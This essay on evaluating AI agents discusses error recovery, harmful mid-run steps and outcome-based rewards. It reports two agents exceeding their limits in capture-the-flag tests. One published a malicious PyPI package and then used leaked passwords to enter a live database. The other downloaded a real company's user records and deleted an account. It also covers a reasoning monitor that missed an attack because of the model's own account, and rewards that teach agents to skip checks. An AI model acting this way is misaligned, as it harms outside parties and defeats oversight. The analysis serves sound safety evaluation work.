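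### Recovery can be a skill

The remainder function gives the right result for odd numbers only by coincidence, despite its faulty line, so a tester learns nothing good about the function from those results. An agent that notices it has tracked the toaster instead of the kettle, however, has done something useful and may well catch such a mistake again.

Some evidence suggests that recovery depends on the agent's ability and not only on luck. Von Recum and colleagues planted a disturbance in one model's reasoning and let a different model finish the solution. The result depended almost entirely on which model finished. The small R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B usually got the right answer on 65.3% of problems when it finished its own disturbed solutions, and on 67.1% when it finished those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. When QwQ-32B finished the small model's disturbed solutions, the figure was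 97.1%.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", became more common just after a disturbance. They may help models recover, since rewording the reasoning removed about half of them and also lowered accuracy. But adding just the word "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by at most about one percentage point. These experiments used only problems that every model had already solved, and a model may recover much less often on problems at the limit of its ability.

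Software can also recover from errors by design. Engineers have long built systems that save their state at intervals so that they can return to it (checkpointing), offset actions that they can't undo (compensation), or have several components do the same job in case one goes wrong (redundancy). In both software and agent runs, then, an error can disappear by accident or through deliberate recovery, and an outcome check can't distinguish between the two.

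Wang and colleagues explain why these methods work less well for agents. Suppose a refund agent requests a $60 payment and then loses its connection. An ordinary program would send the identical request again, and the payment system would detect the duplicate. An agent writes a new request, perhaps with a different note or reference, so the system may pay twice. Restoring the agent to an earlier state may not prevent the next mistake. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

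The practice of testing recovery as a feature does carry over from fault-tolerant software. Testers inject errors and record whether the system detected and repaired them, as well as whether the final output was right. Fan and colleagues partly apply this to agents, since their labelling rules count a step as correct if it identifies and corrects an earlier error.

### When the step is the failure

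Some steps do damage as soon as the agent takes them. Fan and colleagues point out that a model working on a math problem can go back and correct a line, while an agent may already have sent the wrong email or deleted an essential file. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a task as having a goal, conditions that must hold throughout, and a set of actions that the agent may take. An agent that discloses a customer's data without permission has failed, even if its final answer is correct.

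The incidents at Anthropic are a severe example. The company's models were working on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret, the flag. The prompts incorrectly stated that the model had no internet access, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack.

Claude Mythos 5 had found a document suggesting that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist. The model registered a package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and put malicious code in it. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its passwords, and the model used them to get into that company's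 live database.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

A check that tests only whether the model found the flag gives the same result whether or not the model attacked anyone else along the way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported the first three incidents after a review of transcripts, but that review missed the fourth. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

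The term "failed error propagation" does not fit these runs, because the wrong actions immediately had effects outside the agent. The problem was that neither the prompt nor the definition of success, which was finding the flag, required the agent to leave other people's systems alone.

Stating the rule made a large difference. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run, the model accessed the real company's system in about 69% of replays. That fell to about 23% when a banner on the system said that access was not permitted, mostly without the model trying to change anything. The model never accessed the system when the operator explicitly prohibited it. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

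Ordinary software can also fail partway through a run and still produce a correct final output. A program that charges a card twice has failed at the moment of the second charge, even if it later displays the correct balance. The definitions by Avižienis and colleagues already cover an unauthorised action in the middle of a run, because a program can deliver service to its user many times before it ends. Agents differ from such programs mostly in degree. A payment program can do only what its code allows, while an agent with a command line and an internet connection can take actions that nobody thought to prohibit.

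The refund issued without a delivery look-up, described at the start, could be a hidden fault or a failure, depending on why the shop requires the look-up. If the only purpose is to avoid paying people who don't qualify, skipping it is a fault that can go unnoticed when the delivery date happens to make the customer eligible. If the shop also has to prove to its auditors that it checked every refund, skipping the look-up is already a failure, whatever the delivery date. Moving a check earlier in the run helps with a hidden fault, but with an unauthorised step, someone has to write down the rule before any check can enforce it.

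### Scores that train the agent

The faulty numZero skips the first item in the list no matter how many tests it passes or fails. But developers often use an agent's scores to change the agent. Fan and colleagues describe two common methods. One trains the model to imitate successful runs. The other, reinforcement learning, makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. In both, the training signal often comes only from the outcome.

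A model can then learn from a run that contains a masked fault. Sahoo and colleagues note that the coding runs in training collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith are commonly selected by whether they passed. A run that passed by luck is therefore included as an example to imitate, just as a careful solution is.

Reinforcement learning is more complicated because it also uses the failures. Suppose the invented refund agent checks the delivery date in half of its training runs and skips the check in the other half. Nine in ten customers qualify, and a correct outcome earns a reward of 1. The average reward is then 1 for runs with the check, 0.9 for runs without it, and 0.95 overall. If training strengthens behaviour that scores above the overall average and weakens behaviour that scores below it, according to the size of the difference, checking gets +0.05 and skipping gets −0.05. Over many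 runs, the agent should learn to check the date.

The agent learns to check only from the one customer in ten who doesn't qualify. If every customer in the training set qualifies, both habits earn the same reward and training doesn't favor the check, because an outcome reward can't discourage a fault that the outcome check can't detect. If the developer also deducts more than 0.1 for the time the extra look-up takes, training will teach the agent to skip it.

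In 2022, before agents were common, Uesato and colleagues trained models on math word problems, using feedback either on the final answer (an outcome reward) or on each step (a process reward). According to Mohammadi's summary, the rates of wrong final answers were similar, but models needed feedback on the steps to get their reasoning steps right. Comparing only the final answers would have missed this main difference between the models.

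Later work doesn't show that process rewards are always better. The three small models described earlier, which learned to judge only final results, also became somewhat better at finding the first wrong step, so an outcome reward can teach something about steps. Process rewards also have to come from a checker, which makes mistakes. If, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues found, the text of a correct solution doesn't reveal which steps mattered, a reward based on that text will often credit the wrong ones.

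Not every bad habit comes from the reward. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident and found no single cause. Examples of it appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced the problem on a separate test.

Tests influence software as well, through the people and tools that change it. A programmer may edit a function until the tests pass, and an automatic repair tool may produce a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug. Testers guard against this by withholding some tests, and evaluators of agents can do the same. Evaluators also need to repeat their measurements after training. If an outcome check misses 60% of an agent's faulty runs and the developer then trains the agent on that check, the remaining faults will tend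 to be the ones the check misses.

Moving to step checks doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the transcripts of the incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's account of a simulated internet led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Using such a monitor as a reward could train models to write more persuasive accounts. At least one check should therefore play no part in training, and it should examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote.
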